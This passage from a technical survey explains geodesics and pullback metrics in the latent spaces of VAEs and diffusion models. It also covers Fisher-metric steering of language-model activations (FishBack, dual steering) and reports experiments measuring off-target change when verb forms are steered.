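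E = (1/2δt) Σᵢ ‖f(zᵢ₊₁) − f(zᵢ)‖², with δt = 1/T.

The gradient for an interior point is

∂E/∂zᵢ = −(1/δt) Jᵀ [ f(zᵢ₊₁) − 2f(zᵢ) + f(zᵢ₋₁) ].

The bracket is twice the difference between the average of the two neighbouring pictures and the current picture. Multiplying by Jᵀ discards the part of this difference that no small change to the latent point could produce, and converts the rest into a direction in latent space. Gradient descent moves each point until its picture is as close to its neighbours' average as it can be while staying on the surface.

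This method needs only the decoder and its first derivatives, and it never forms or inverts G. For a decoder that returns distributions, Arvanitidis and colleagues replace each squared distance with the KL divergence between neighbouring outputs and optimise the control points of a smooth curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses the same kind of energy minimisation with decoders trained on language-model activations. *Latent Space Non-Linear Statistics* (Kühnel, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) instead trains a small network to predict the metric, which cut the time to follow a geodesic for 100 steps from about 30 seconds to 30 milliseconds.

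The solver can settle on a path that is shorter than nearby paths but not the shortest overall. If the points along the path are too far apart, the computed energy also leaves out changes in the decoder's output between them.

### What the early experiments gained

The clearest early gain was in clustering. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg trained VAEs on three sets of handwritten digits, with 1,000 pictures of each digit, and clustered the latent points with a standard algorithm. They scored the clusters by how well they matched the true digits. Geodesic distance raised the score from 77.6% to 94.3% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, from 77.8% to 89.5% for 3, 4 and 7, and from 64.9% to 81.1% for 5, 6 and 9.

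Training a VAE packs the latent points into one round cloud, so straight-line distances reveal little about where one digit ends and another begins. Geodesic distances do show these borders, because the predicted spread rises between clusters. The comparison doesn't separate the contributions of the metric's two terms, and the spread term may well account for most of the difference.

The same researchers compared paths between images of a 0 and a 1. The image changed more gradually along the geodesic than along the straight line, where it changed abruptly at the border between the digits.

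Results on photographs were much weaker. Shao and colleagues trained VAEs with 32 latent dimensions on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity faces, and on SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View. Geodesics were shorter than straight lines, but by much less than on the saddle. They also tested how well distances between images matched groupings by hair colour and open or closed mouth for faces, and by digit for house numbers. On a scale where 1 is best, geodesic distance scored 0.778 on faces against 0.764 for straight-line distance, and 0.9025 against 0.9021 on house numbers. When they changed hair colour or opened a mouth by adding a latent difference vector, much as linear steering does, the results looked very close to those produced with geodesics.

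Shao and colleagues concluded that the surfaces these models learn have almost no curvature. For straight latent lines to be close to geodesics, the latent coordinates must also be nearly undistorted. A sheet of paper has no curvature, but if we draw a distorted grid on it, a line that is straight in the grid's coordinates is no longer the shortest route. The small differences in path length suggest that these models' latent coordinates had little distortion.

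Two features of the experiment limit how far this result extends. Shao and colleagues used only the mean of the decoder, so their paths could not bend to avoid regions where the decoder is uncertain. Faces may also be an unusually easy case. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, measured how much a decoder expands the latent space around different pictures. The expansion was nearly uniform for the faces in CelebA but varied widely for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which contain pictures of many kinds of objects. Their measure captures changes in volume but not in direction, so it doesn't show how much geodesics would bend.

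Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, compared straight lines with shorter paths across a whole latent space rather than in a few hand-picked examples. They trained a VAE with two latent dimensions on the digits 2, 4, 5 and 7, and drew 1,000 random starting points. From each point, they took a straight step in the direction that changes the picture fastest, which they expected to be the worst case for a straight line. They then searched for a shorter path between the same endpoints. The paths they found were 10.2% shorter on average, but the reduction varied greatly across the latent space.

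Their search finds shorter paths but may not find the shortest, so the true reduction could be larger. However, they deliberately chose directions unfavourable to straight lines, so the reduction would probably be smaller for a typical line. A path that is 10% shorter also might not look any better.

### Which output to measure

Michelis and Becker also attached a digit classifier to the decoder, so that the metric measured changes in the classifier's probabilities instead of changes in the pixels. The new geodesics passed through as few digits as possible on the way from one digit to another. Under the pixel metric, the path between the same endpoints passed through several other digits.

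Under the classifier's metric, confident predictions of different digits are all equally far apart, so each additional digit on a path adds that same distance again. The shortest path therefore skips intermediate digits, which is useful for turning a 2 into a 7 directly but not for producing a gradual sequence of similar shapes.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) identifies a further problem with metrics built from ordinary image classifiers. These classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial changes, small alterations that people barely notice but that flip the classifier's answer. Geodesics of such a metric can therefore follow adversarial routes, where the label changes without a meaningful change in the picture. Pixel distance does not solve the problem, because it ignores meaning. The paper instead measures distance with a classifier trained to resist adversarial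 changes.

Steering language models has the same weakness, because a metric based on next-token probabilities cannot be used to detect an unnatural activation that produces the desired probabilities.

### Distances that survive retraining

Recent work has focused more on distances than on how paths look. Biologists, for example, use latent spaces to judge which cells are closely related, and they need answers that don't depend on the random numbers used in training.

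Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, proved that geodesic distances match between two trained models under certain conditions. The models must produce the same distribution of data, and each decoder must be smooth and never map two latent points to the same output. A smooth map then connects the two latent spaces and preserves every geodesic distance, angle and volume. Straight-line distances are not guaranteed to match unless the decoder's surface is flat.

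In outline, the proof is that both decoders describe the same surface, so we can map a point in the first latent space to the surface, and from there to a point in the second. Each metric measures lengths on the surface, so any path keeps its length under this mapping.

Real models never match exactly, so the researchers tested the idea by training a model 30 times from different random starting points. They measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test pictures in every trained version, then divided each distance's standard deviation across versions by its mean. Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line distances, both on three classes of handwritten digits and on CelebA. The result held on CelebA even though that model, which had 64 latent dimensions, used a decoder that did not guarantee different outputs for different latent points, as the theorem requires.

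Even so, the two kinds of path between a pair of faces produced nearly identical pictures. The geodesic gave a more reproducible number but not a noticeably better transition, which agrees with what Shao and colleagues found eight years earlier.

The theorem does not cover language models as they stand, because different activations can give the same next-token distribution. The distance also depends on the metric we choose for the output, and Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that this choice directly affects the results.

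### Training a latent space to be flat

Researchers who control a model's training can shape its latent space so that straight lines can replace geodesics. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (Palma, Rybakov et al., 2025) does this for gene-expression data, which count the RNA molecules from each gene in a cell. Many methods in this field predict how cells develop by drawing straight lines in a VAE's latent space, assuming that those lines correspond to realistic sequences of cells.

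The decoder returns a distribution over counts for each gene, so Palma and colleagues use the pullback Fisher metric. They add a penalty to the training objective:

L_flat = average of ‖G(z) − αI‖²,

where the norm sums the squares of all the matrix entries. Training adjusts the scale α along with the network. If the penalty reached zero everywhere, G would be the same multiple of the identity at every point, and all geodesics would be straight. They call the resulting model FlatVI.

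On simulated cells, the researchers compared each cell's three nearest neighbours by straight-line distance with its three nearest by geodesic distance. The two lists overlapped by 66% without the penalty, 63% with the weakest penalty they tried, and 80% with the strongest.

They then used two real data sets of cells recorded at successive times, one of human embryonic cells as they differentiate and one of mouse cells as they turn back into stem cells. They left out one time point at a time and predicted its cells from those at the other time points, with a method that learns from straight lines in the latent space. The main baseline was a standard VAE.

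| Data set | Distance between predicted and real cells | Standard VAE | FlatVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human embryonic cells | in the latent space | 2.07 | 1.54 |
| | in decoded gene counts | 43.36 | 41.99 |
| Mouse cells | in the latent space | 2.07 | 1.64 |
| | in decoded gene counts | 103.29 | 97.12 |

The improvement was 21% to 26% in the latent space but only 3% to 6% in gene counts. The comparison in gene counts is fairer, because each model has its own latent scale and the penalty can alter that scale. In a third data set, of pancreas cells, a separate analysis program found all six known end states of development using FlatVI's latent space, but only five using the standard VAE's.

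Flattening has drawbacks. On the map of the Earth, Nazari and colleagues used a milder penalty that only encourages the decoder to expand every area by the same factor. This brought the continents closer to their true relative sizes, but the reconstruction error was twice that of the ordinary autoencoder. Palma and colleagues assume that exactly one geodesic joins any two cells, which is wrong for cyclic processes such as cell division. Days of the week, a common example in work on language models, also form a cycle.

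### Diffusion models

Many newer image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, using a network to estimate what to remove at each step. Their latent spaces are large. *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space* (2025) works with a 16,384-dimensional latent space in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model.

Size is one difficulty. Another is that the geodesic between two pictures in a diffusion model can be a plain cross-fade. A diffusion model can run without any randomness after the first draw, and it then maps each noise vector to one picture with the same number of entries. This map is invertible, so if we pull pixel distance back through it, the geodesic in noise space is the path that decodes to the shortest path in pixel space. That shortest path is a straight line, which is a cross-fade. A VAE avoids this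 because its few latent dimensions keep the path on a narrow surface of pictures.

Researchers have therefore looked for other metrics. *Probability Density Geodesics* makes a step longer where pictures are improbable, so its geodesics tend to pass through regions of realistic pictures. This penalises empty regions directly, whereas Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg used the decoder's spread to penalise them.

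*Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives its metric from the Jacobian of the score, which is the gradient of a picture's log probability. A diffusion model learns to approximate this score. Geodesics computed on clean pictures gave poor results, probably because the model memorises individual training pictures and the score changes erratically around them. The method therefore works on pictures with some noise added.

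Another proposed metric combines the identity matrix with the outer product of the score with itself, by analogy with Fisher information. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) shows that the outer product penalises movement in only one direction at each point, although very many directions usually lead away from realistic pictures. The penalty is sufficient only if the realistic pictures form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space.

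*The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the metric closest to the one used for language models. A noisy picture could have come from many clean ones, and the model defines a probability distribution over them. The paper applies the Fisher metric to this distribution, measuring how it changes as the noisy picture and the noise level change, so a path can add or remove noise along the way. Calculating a path's length doesn't require running the whole denoising process, which makes geodesics practical to compute. The paper uses them to find how a molecule moves from one shape to another, with results competitive with the best specialised methods, and can make the path avoid chosen regions. In this application the path itself is useful, because chemists want to know the intermediate shapes.

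Several 2026 methods for editing pictures use local geometry without computing a full geodesic. *GeoEdit* (2026) makes small random changes to the latent vector and treats the main directions in which the picture varies as those that keep it realistic. It keeps only the part of the desired edit that lies along these directions, takes a short step, and periodically adds a little noise and removes it to correct drift. *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) applies a pullback metric to a diffusion model's conditioning input, such as the visible part of a picture with a hole in it. It then picks the directions that change the output most, so that the model fills the hole in varied ways.

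*Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) gives one reason for this turn. It calls solving the geodesic equation intractable for a diffusion network, because the Christoffel symbols require derivatives of JᵀJ. That objection doesn't apply to the discretised energy, which needs only first derivatives. Minimising this energy still takes a lot of computation, since every round of optimisation runs a large network at every point on the path.

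### When a geodesic was worth computing

Geodesics can only improve on straight lines if the metric changes between the endpoints. It changed a lot on the saddle and at the borders between digits, but little between faces. In a language model, G is uneven across directions at individual activations, which is a good reason to correct the direction of a small step. This is not evidence that geodesics bend, because a metric can be extremely uneven across directions and still be the same at every point. A direct test would compare the length of the straight line with that of the shortest path a solver can find, as Michelis and Becker did.

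Curved paths were useful only when the metric made paths through unrealistic regions longer. In VAEs, researchers had to build this property into the decoder, and in several diffusion models they defined the metric to include it. The pullback Fisher metric of a language model has no term for how unusual an activation is, so its geodesics may leave the region of normal activations whenever that shortens the path through the output distributions.

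How useful geodesics were also depended on the purpose. They brought measurable gains in clustering and in comparisons between retrained models, which both need reliable distances. Studying molecular transitions requires the intermediate states. Simply getting from one face to another requires neither, and steering is similar when only the activation at the end of the path matters.

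## Which small step changes a chosen behaviour with the least other change?

When steering has a goal but no fixed endpoint, we first score the behaviour, for example by how much more likely "runs" is than "run" as the next token. The natural-gradient step changes the next-token distribution less than any other small step that raises the score by the same amount.

### Deriving the step

Let q be the gradient of the score at the current activation, so that a small step δ raises the score by qᵀδ. The same step changes the output distribution by about ½δᵀGδ nats. To raise the score by ρ as cheaply as possible, we

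minimise ½ δᵀGδ subject to qᵀδ = ρ.

With a Lagrange multiplier ν, the solution is the point where the derivatives of ½δᵀGδ − ν(qᵀδ − ρ) with respect to δ vanish, which gives Gδ = νq. If G has an inverse, then δ = νG⁻¹q, and the constraint determines ν:

δ* = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q), at a cost of ρ² / (2qᵀG⁻¹q).

Wang and colleagues base FishBack on this formula, and Picozzi uses it with the damped metric in place of G. When G is the identity, the step becomes ρq/‖q‖², which is linear steering along q.

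In the three-token example, suppose the score is the first entry of the activation, so that q = (1, 0). Every step that raises this score by ρ has the form (ρ, s), where we can choose s. Linear steering sets s to zero, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.444ρ². With the matrix H from that example, H⁻¹q = (1.5, 1.5), so the corrected step is (ρ, ρ). Its KL divergence is about 0.333ρ², a quarter less. The linear step changes the three logits by 2ρ, 0 and 0, and the corrected step changes them by 2ρ, ρ and 0. KL divergence depends on the variance of these changes, and raising the second logit by ρ reduces that variance.

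Any other step with the same gain changes the output more than δ* does, and Wang and colleagues prove that the excess is exactly ½(δ − δ*)ᵀG(δ − δ*). In the example, the two steps differ by (0, ρ), so the excess is 0.111ρ². A steering vector can therefore point far away from δ* and still change the output only slightly more, provided that the difference lies in directions that hardly affect the output. This makes the angle between two steering vectors a poor guide to how much more one changes the output than the other.

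The ratio of the linear step's squared length under G to the minimum is (qᵀGq)(qᵀG⁻¹q)/‖q‖⁴. It equals 1 when q is an eigenvector of G, however uneven the metric is. It is at most (κ + 1)²/4κ, where κ is the condition number of G. In the example, the ratio is 1.33 and the limit is 2.08. For a condition number of 12,000, the limit is about 3,000. The minimum can therefore be far below the linear step's value when the metric is uneven, but how far depends on how q is spread over the eigenvectors.

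### Penalising the disturbance instead

We can also maximise the gain minus a penalty, qᵀδ − (λ/2)δᵀGδ. The solution, G⁻¹q/λ, has the same direction as δ*, and λ sets its length.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, apply this idea at the last layer. Their score is a reward for a whole response, which comes from a separate model or from unit tests on generated code. They add a different vector at each token position and improve all the vectors by gradient ascent on the penalised reward, which avoids inverting the metric. They average H over responses from the unsteered model and keep it fixed. They prove that, for small vectors, the gradient of this penalty matches that of the KL divergence between whole responses to first order.

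One experiment compared penalties on 100 prompts with a model of 1.2 billion parameters. The Fisher penalty gave an average reward of 9.60, with a KL divergence of 47.5 nats summed over the response. Without a penalty, the reward was 9.31 and the divergence 162.2. A penalty on the vectors' squared length gave a reward of only 8.39, but the divergence was 0.92. Because the two penalties ended at such different divergences, these results can't show which one gives more reward at the same divergence.

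### Why a gradient needs a metric

Converting the gradient q into a step that can be added to an activation requires a way of measuring distance, even though q and the activation are both lists of 4,096 numbers. Each entry of q is the increase in the score per unit increase in the matching entry of the activation, whereas a step is a change in the activation itself.

Suppose that near latitude 60° the air pressure rises by one unit per degree of latitude northward and one unit per degree of longitude eastward. The gradient in these coordinates is (1, 1). A degree of longitude there is only half as long as a degree of latitude, so the pressure rises twice as fast per kilometre going east as going north. The steepest route therefore goes two kilometres east for every kilometre north. That is four degrees of longitude for every degree of latitude, which is G⁻¹q up to a constant.

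Unlike a step along the gradient, the corrected step also keeps the same direction when the coordinates change. In the stretched version of the three-token model, G⁻¹q for the same score is (3, 1.5), which is (1.5, 1.5) in the original coordinates, the same direction as before. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* calls adding a probe's weights directly to an activation a "type mismatch".

This objection applies to steering along gradients or probe weights, but not to CAA. CAA adds a difference between average activations, which is already a displacement and so rescales with the coordinates. However, nothing in how CAA constructs this vector keeps changes to other behaviour small.

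### How FishBack takes its steps

FishBack uses a probe β at the last layer, a difference between average activations for the two versions of a concept. Wang and colleagues tested three changes of verb form: "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". The score is β·z, and the method raises it by changing the activation at an earlier layer:

1. Carry the probe back through the later layers to get q = Jᵀβ.
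2. Compute G, add damping, and solve (G + αI)δ = q.
3. Take a short step based on δ.
4. Recompute q and G at the new activation, and repeat.

Each run takes 30 steps. Wang and colleagues track the concept probability, which is the probability of the inflected forms divided by the combined probability of the inflected and base forms. Their targets for this probability are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. When a step jumps past a target, they search between the two neighbouring activations for the point where the probability crosses it. They recompute everything exactly on GPT-2 Small and use an approximation on the larger models.

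The step in FishBack is not exactly the one in the theorem. Wang and colleagues split the solved direction into a part along q and a part at right angles to it, then recombine them in fixed proportions:

step direction = c q̂ + √(1 − c²) δ̂⊥,

where q̂ and δ̂⊥ have length one, and c is 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the two 8-billion-parameter models. They do this because the solved direction can have such a small component along q that reaching the target would take impractically large steps.

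That problem occurs in the early layers of GPT-2 Small, where the median cosine between q and the solved direction is 0.13 at layer 3 and 0.19 at layer 6. But on the larger models the median cosine is already between 0.68 and 0.87, so setting the cosine to 0.5 turns the step further from q than the direction the theorem gives, and slows progress toward the target.

In the three-token example, the corrected step has a cosine of 0.71 with q. Forcing the cosine down to 0.5 raises the amount of other change from 0.333ρ² to 0.393ρ², which removes more than half of the reduction relative to linear steering. Forcing it down to 0.3 raises the amount to 0.861ρ², nearly twice that of the linear step. The optimality theorem therefore does not cover the steps FishBack takes, and the case for those steps has to come from experiments. These figures don't estimate how much extra change FishBack's steps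 cause in real models, which have many more dimensions.

### When the least total change is also the least off-target change

The quantity ½δᵀGδ measures all change in the output distribution, including the intended change. In steering, we mainly want to limit off-target change. Minimising total change and minimising off-target change are equivalent when the concept is separable, meaning that the output distribution splits into one part for the concept and another for everything else.

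Suppose a model is completing "This is my", and we want to make female relatives as likely as male ones:

| Next token | Before steering | After ideal steering |
|---|---|---|
| father | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| mother | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| uncle | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| aunt | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| friend | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before steering, the male word is four times as likely as the female one in both pairs. We can therefore describe the distribution by a concept part (80% male, 20% female) and a content part (50% parent, 25% parent's sibling, 25% friend). Ideal steering changes only the concept part.

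For separable distributions, the total KL divergence is

m₀ × KL(concept part) + KL(content part),

where m₀ is the probability that the pairs hold before steering, here 0.75. Every step that reaches even odds has the same first term, 0.145 nats. The step with the least total change must then also have the least change in content. Wang and colleagues prove this for small steps, and *The Information Geometry of Softmax* proves it at the last layer for moves of any size.

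Separability is a strong condition because the odds must be the same in every pair, both at the start and at every activation where the step could end. A context such as "Happy Mother's Day to my" probably breaks it, because it favours "mother" over "father" more strongly than "aunt" over "uncle". Separability can also hold at the start and fail after a step. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the log-odds of two pairs are t and 2t. Both pairs have even odds at t = 0, but at t = 1 the odds are 2.7 to 1 in one pair and 7.4 to 1 in the other. The odds always match if all pairs have the same difference between their unembedding rows.

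The theorem also requires the score to determine the concept probability. The three-token example fails this requirement if our aim is to make the first token more likely. For the same rise in the score, the linear step raises that token's probability by about 0.444ρ, and the corrected step by only 0.333ρ. If we scale both steps to raise the probability equally, the corrected step disturbs the output a third more than the linear one. If we instead use the log-odds of the first token as the score, the corrected step runs along (1, 0), as the linear step does. The corrected step raises whatever score we choose with the least change to the output, so a poorly chosen score can make the correction harmful.

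The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the step with the least total change scores best on Wang and colleagues' measure of off-target change. They leave out the concept's word pairs, rescale the remaining tokens' probabilities to add up to one, and calculate the KL divergence among those tokens. In the theorem, this divergence has a weight of 1 − m₀, and the rest of the content change comes from the pairs. In the contexts Wang and colleagues chose, the pairs held at least 70% of the probability, so the weight is at most 0.3. This undercuts their argument that the divergence dominates because the concept tokens hold little probability.

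### Dual steering at the last layer

At the last layer J is the identity matrix, and the corrected direction is H⁻¹β. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* had already derived this direction under the name dual steering. Its starting point is a second set of coordinates for the output distribution, the average unembedding row w̄. Each activation z has a dual coordinate w̄(z), and as long as H is invertible everywhere, each w̄ comes from only one z. Linear steering adds a multiple of the probe to z. Dual steering adds it to the dual coordinate instead:

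w̄(z_t) = w̄(z₀) + tβ.

The main theorem is that if an activation has the smallest KL divergence from the original output among all activations with a given probe reading β·z = c, it lies on this dual line. The proof again uses a Lagrange argument. The gradient of the divergence with respect to z is w̄(z) − w̄(z₀), which must be a multiple of β at the constrained minimum. Unlike the formula for a single corrected step, this result holds for moves of any size.

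In the three-token example, raising z₁ from 0 to 1 by linear steering changes the output by 0.474 nats. One large corrected step to (1, 1) changes it by 0.309 nats, and dual steering, which ends at about (1, 1.43), changes it by 0.289 nats. The direction of the corrected step changes along the path, so methods of this kind recompute it.

Unlike ordinary activations, dual coordinates are bounded, because they are averages of unembedding rows and can't lie outside the region that the rows enclose. In the example, the dual line keeps the second token's probability at one third and moves probability from the third token to the first. The line ends when the third token has none left, so the first token's probability can never exceed two thirds, even though the score z₁ grows without limit.

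Steering a language model can start at this boundary. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the covariance matrix H has almost no variation in the direction from "father" to "mother", and the equation for the step has no usable solution. The researchers therefore solve (H + αI)v = β with α = 0.005 and take a short step of fixed length along v. At first this spreads the probability over more tokens, which restores variation in the missing direction. As a result, the path only approximates the dual line.

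The tests of dual steering used Gemma 3 4B and MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. The language tasks changed verbs to other forms and English words to French ones. The image tasks changed colours, shapes or objects, such as carrots to broccoli. Dual steering did better than linear steering in the main tests on all three measures: the total probability on the pairs, the KL divergence of the content part, and changes in the ranking of its items. The two methods were compared at equal concept probability, so the advantage can't come from changing the concept less.

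For a prompt ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", linear steering toward third-person verbs moved a lot of probability to the unrelated token "to" along the way. Dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". With the caption "a photo of one cat", linear steering toward dogs temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog the top result.

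Linear steering sometimes preserved the content part well, especially when the probe was a difference between average activations. It tended to work when the total probability on the pairs stayed constant, though the ranking of unrelated items could still shift. The tests also showed that the theorem's assumption about the probe was not strictly true. At the same probe reading, activations on dual paths typically had a lower concept probability than natural activations, much as the corrected step in the three-token example raises the first token less.

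The metric also has to be computed for the layer where the step is taken. Wang and colleagues tried using H, the last layer's metric, at earlier layers without carrying it back to them. In the two larger models, the resulting directions were nearly parallel to q, with median cosines of 0.90 to 0.95, so the metric corrected almost nothing.

### Gradient flows, dual straight lines and shortest paths

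As the corrected steps shrink, they approach a gradient flow in which the activation moves at velocity G(h)⁻¹q(h). At the last layer, the dual coordinate then moves at velocity HH⁻¹β = β, so the flow is a straight line in dual coordinates. *Huygens' equations and the gradient-flow equations in information geometry* (2021) describes the general case, in which gradient flows that are nonlinear in one set of coordinates become linear in the dual set.

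If the layers between two points in the network compute an invertible function, they only change coordinates, so the undamped flow produces the same sequence of next-token distributions from either point. The least other change needed for a small gain in the chosen behaviour is also the same at both points, although the amount caused by the linear step differs. Damping, finite steps and FishBack's fixed proportions break this equivalence in practice, and later tokens may still respond differently to changes made at different layers.

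A dual straight line is a geodesic in a broader sense than a locally shortest path. A connection is a rule for comparing directions at neighbouring points, and a path that keeps its direction under this rule is a geodesic of that connection. The metric determines one connection, called Levi-Civita, whose geodesics are the locally shortest paths. A softmax layer also has an exponential connection, whose geodesics are straight lines in z, and a mixture connection, whose geodesics are straight lines in w̄. Linear steering at the last layer therefore also follows a geodesic in the broader sense.

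The three kinds of path pass through different outputs. If a three-token model moves from probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the third token's probability at the midpoint is 4.8% on the straight line in z, 1.0% on the dual line and 1.7% on the shortest path under the Fisher metric. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* shows a similar effect in a language model. Halfway between a context that leads to "Paris" and one that leads to "Berlin", the straight line in z favours tokens that suit both contexts, such as "the" and "called". At the midpoint of the dual line, both city names remain likely.

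Sharon and Kuhnle (2026), in *How Inefficient Is Natural Gradient Descent?*, calculated how much longer the dual line can be than the shortest path. With two possible outcomes, they are the same length because there is only one route. With three or more outcomes, and every distribution over them available, the dual line is always less than π/(2√2) ≈ 1.11 times as long as the shortest path. In the three-token example, dual steering from z₁ = 0 to z₁ = 1 follows a path about 0.3% longer than the shortest one.

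The 11% limit may not apply to a language model, because its last layer can produce only a small part of all possible distributions. For some other families of distributions, such as Gaussians with varying covariance, Sharon and Kuhnle prove that the worst-case ratio grows slowly but without bound as the number of dimensions increases. A longer path is not a problem if only its end matters. Among the activations with the desired probe reading, dual steering picks the one whose output has the least KL divergence from the original output, and this holds however long the path is.

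## How much less do corrected steps disturb other outputs?

When Wang and colleagues steered models to change verb endings, five other methods typically caused 1.4 to 6.5 times as much off-target change as FishBack, except at the deepest layers of the larger models. When they kept FishBack's procedure but made the metric flat, off-target change rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. Picozzi found roughly tenfold advantages for small changes, and could predict them before steering. Both studies measured the disturbance with KL divergence, the quantity that the corrected step is designed to keep small.

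### Changing verb endings in three models

Wang and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B toward third-person, progressive and past-tense verbs. For each concept and model, they searched between 44,000 and 166,000 web texts for places where the model was about to produce one of the verb forms. They kept 50 contexts per concept for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, and 100 for Qwen3-8B. Steering each context at three or four layers gave 1,950 cases.

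They compared FishBack with CAA and four other methods that each add a fixed direction. ActAdd uses a single pair of prompts, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) takes its direction from probes, ReFT learns one by training, and Representation Surgery fits an affine map. They calibrated the range of strengths separately for each method.

Wang and colleagues measured off-target change as the KL divergence over tokens outside the verb pairs. At each of the four target concept probabilities, from 0.3 to 0.9, they divided the other method's divergence by FishBack's. They included only cases in which both methods reached all four targets, and took the geometric mean of each case's four ratios. The table gives the median ratio, followed by the share of cases in which FishBack caused less off-target change. The figures for the two larger models cover only their early and middle layers.

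| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (69% of 332) | 2.22 (69% of 142) | 1.77 (71% of 223) |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (94% of 198) | 3.50 (85% of 84) | 2.93 (85% of 206) |
| ITI | 2.01 (80% of 337) | 3.08 (78% of 113) | 3.61 (88% of 193) |
| ReFT | 2.67 (87% of 329) | 2.20 (71% of 159) | 1.93 (70% of 192) |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (81% of 327) | 2.75 (77% of 141) | 2.11 (74% of 235) |
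| Best of the five in each case | 1.25 (64% of 359) | 1.64 (64% of 221) | 1.49 (67% of 399) |
| FishBack with a flat metric | 1.30 (80% of 366) | 1.79 (70% of 236) | 2.45 (87% of 165) |

The results vary widely around these medians. In the comparison with CAA on GPT-2 Small, the middle half of the ratios runs from 0.81 to 3.03, and FishBack caused more off-target change than CAA in nearly a third of cases.

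The comparison with the best of the five is deliberately harsh, because the best method is chosen for each case after seeing the results, which nobody could do in practice. FishBack still did better in about two thirds of cases.

The same contexts recur at every layer, so Wang and colleagues treat the pooled figures as descriptive and test each combination of concept, layer and competitor separately. They test the logarithms of the ratios because a raw ratio can rise without limit when FishBack does better but can only fall to zero when it does worse. Some results that were significant in an early analysis of raw ratios were no longer significant with logarithms.

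### What the metric contributes

FishBack computes a new direction for every context and updates it after every step, which gives it an advantage over the five baselines that is unrelated to its metric. The flat-metric version shares this advantage because it also recomputes the gradient q at every step, but it moves straight along q. The last row of the table is therefore the best estimate of what the metric adds.

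On Qwen3-8B, the median ratio was 2.45 for the flat-metric version and 1.77 for CAA. This suggests that following a fresh gradient doesn't necessarily disturb other outputs less than adding a fixed average difference. The two figures come from different sets of cases, though, so they don't prove that CAA is better.

When Wang and colleagues used H, the last layer's metric, at earlier layers, it caused 1.35 to 2.72 times as much off-target change as the pullback metric on GPT-2 Small, and 1.41 to 3.56 times as much on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B, too few cases reached all four targets to compare the two metrics reliably. H did worse than the flat metric at three of the four layers tested in GPT-2 Small.

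They conclude that H is the right metric only for the last layer. The theory supports this, but the experiment is a less clean test than it looks. On the larger models, where the direction calculated with H is nearly parallel to q, FishBack takes the part perpendicular to q, however small, and enlarges it until the whole step is at 60° to q. This may be why steps calculated with H reached only 13% to 20% of targets on Qwen3-8B and 22% to 37% on Llama-3-8B.

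### How the gain depends on the layer

FishBack's advantage mostly disappeared in layers about three quarters of the way through the two larger models. The next table counts the significant comparisons at each layer, where each comparison is between FishBack and one competitor on one concept. It also gives the percentage of targets that each of three methods reached.

| Model | Layer | Significant comparisons | FishBack reached | Flat metric reached | CAA reached |
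|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 10 of 16 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |
| | 6 | 14 of 16 | 100 | 100 | 85.2 |
| | 9 | 16 of 18 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| | 11 | 18 of 18 | 91.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 15 of 17 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 56.3 |
| | 16 | 10 of 18 | 100 | 99.8 | 62.4 |
| | 24 | 1 of 18 | 99.7 | 100 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 15 of 18 | 75.2 | 36.3 | 55.0 |
| | 18 | 18 of 18 | 67.9 | 22.7 | 51.7 |
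| | 27 | 2 of 18 | 68.5 | 23.3 | 54.3 |

Wang and colleagues explain the loss with a formula for how much more a flat step changes the output than the exact corrected step does:

ratio = 1 + (variance of the eigenvalues of G) / (their mean)²,

where eigenvalue λᵢ has a weight proportional to qᵢ²/λᵢ, and qᵢ is the component of q along that eigenvector. In the three-token example with q = (1, 0), the weights are 0.64 and 0.36, and the formula gives 1.33. The ratio is close to 1 if the eigenvalues are similar, or if q lies almost entirely along one eigenvector.

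They first argue that the eigenvalues become more even with depth. Between the earliest and deepest layers tested, the condition number falls by a factor of three in Llama-3-8B and forty in Qwen3-8B, which lowers the largest possible gain. But that maximum is still far too high to explain the result. At layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, the condition number is 3,900, which would allow a ratio of up to 975. The condition number is also nearly the same at layer 16, where ten comparisons were significant, compared with one at layer 24.

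The position of q among the eigenvectors is a better candidate. Wang and colleagues measured how far q lies in directions that strongly affect the output, and compared this with FishBack's gain over the flat metric in each case. The rank correlation was near zero at the early layers of the larger models, but reached 0.50 at the deepest layer tested in Llama-3-8B and 0.62 in Qwen3-8B. So the gain that remains at those layers tends to be larger in the cases where the theory predicts it.

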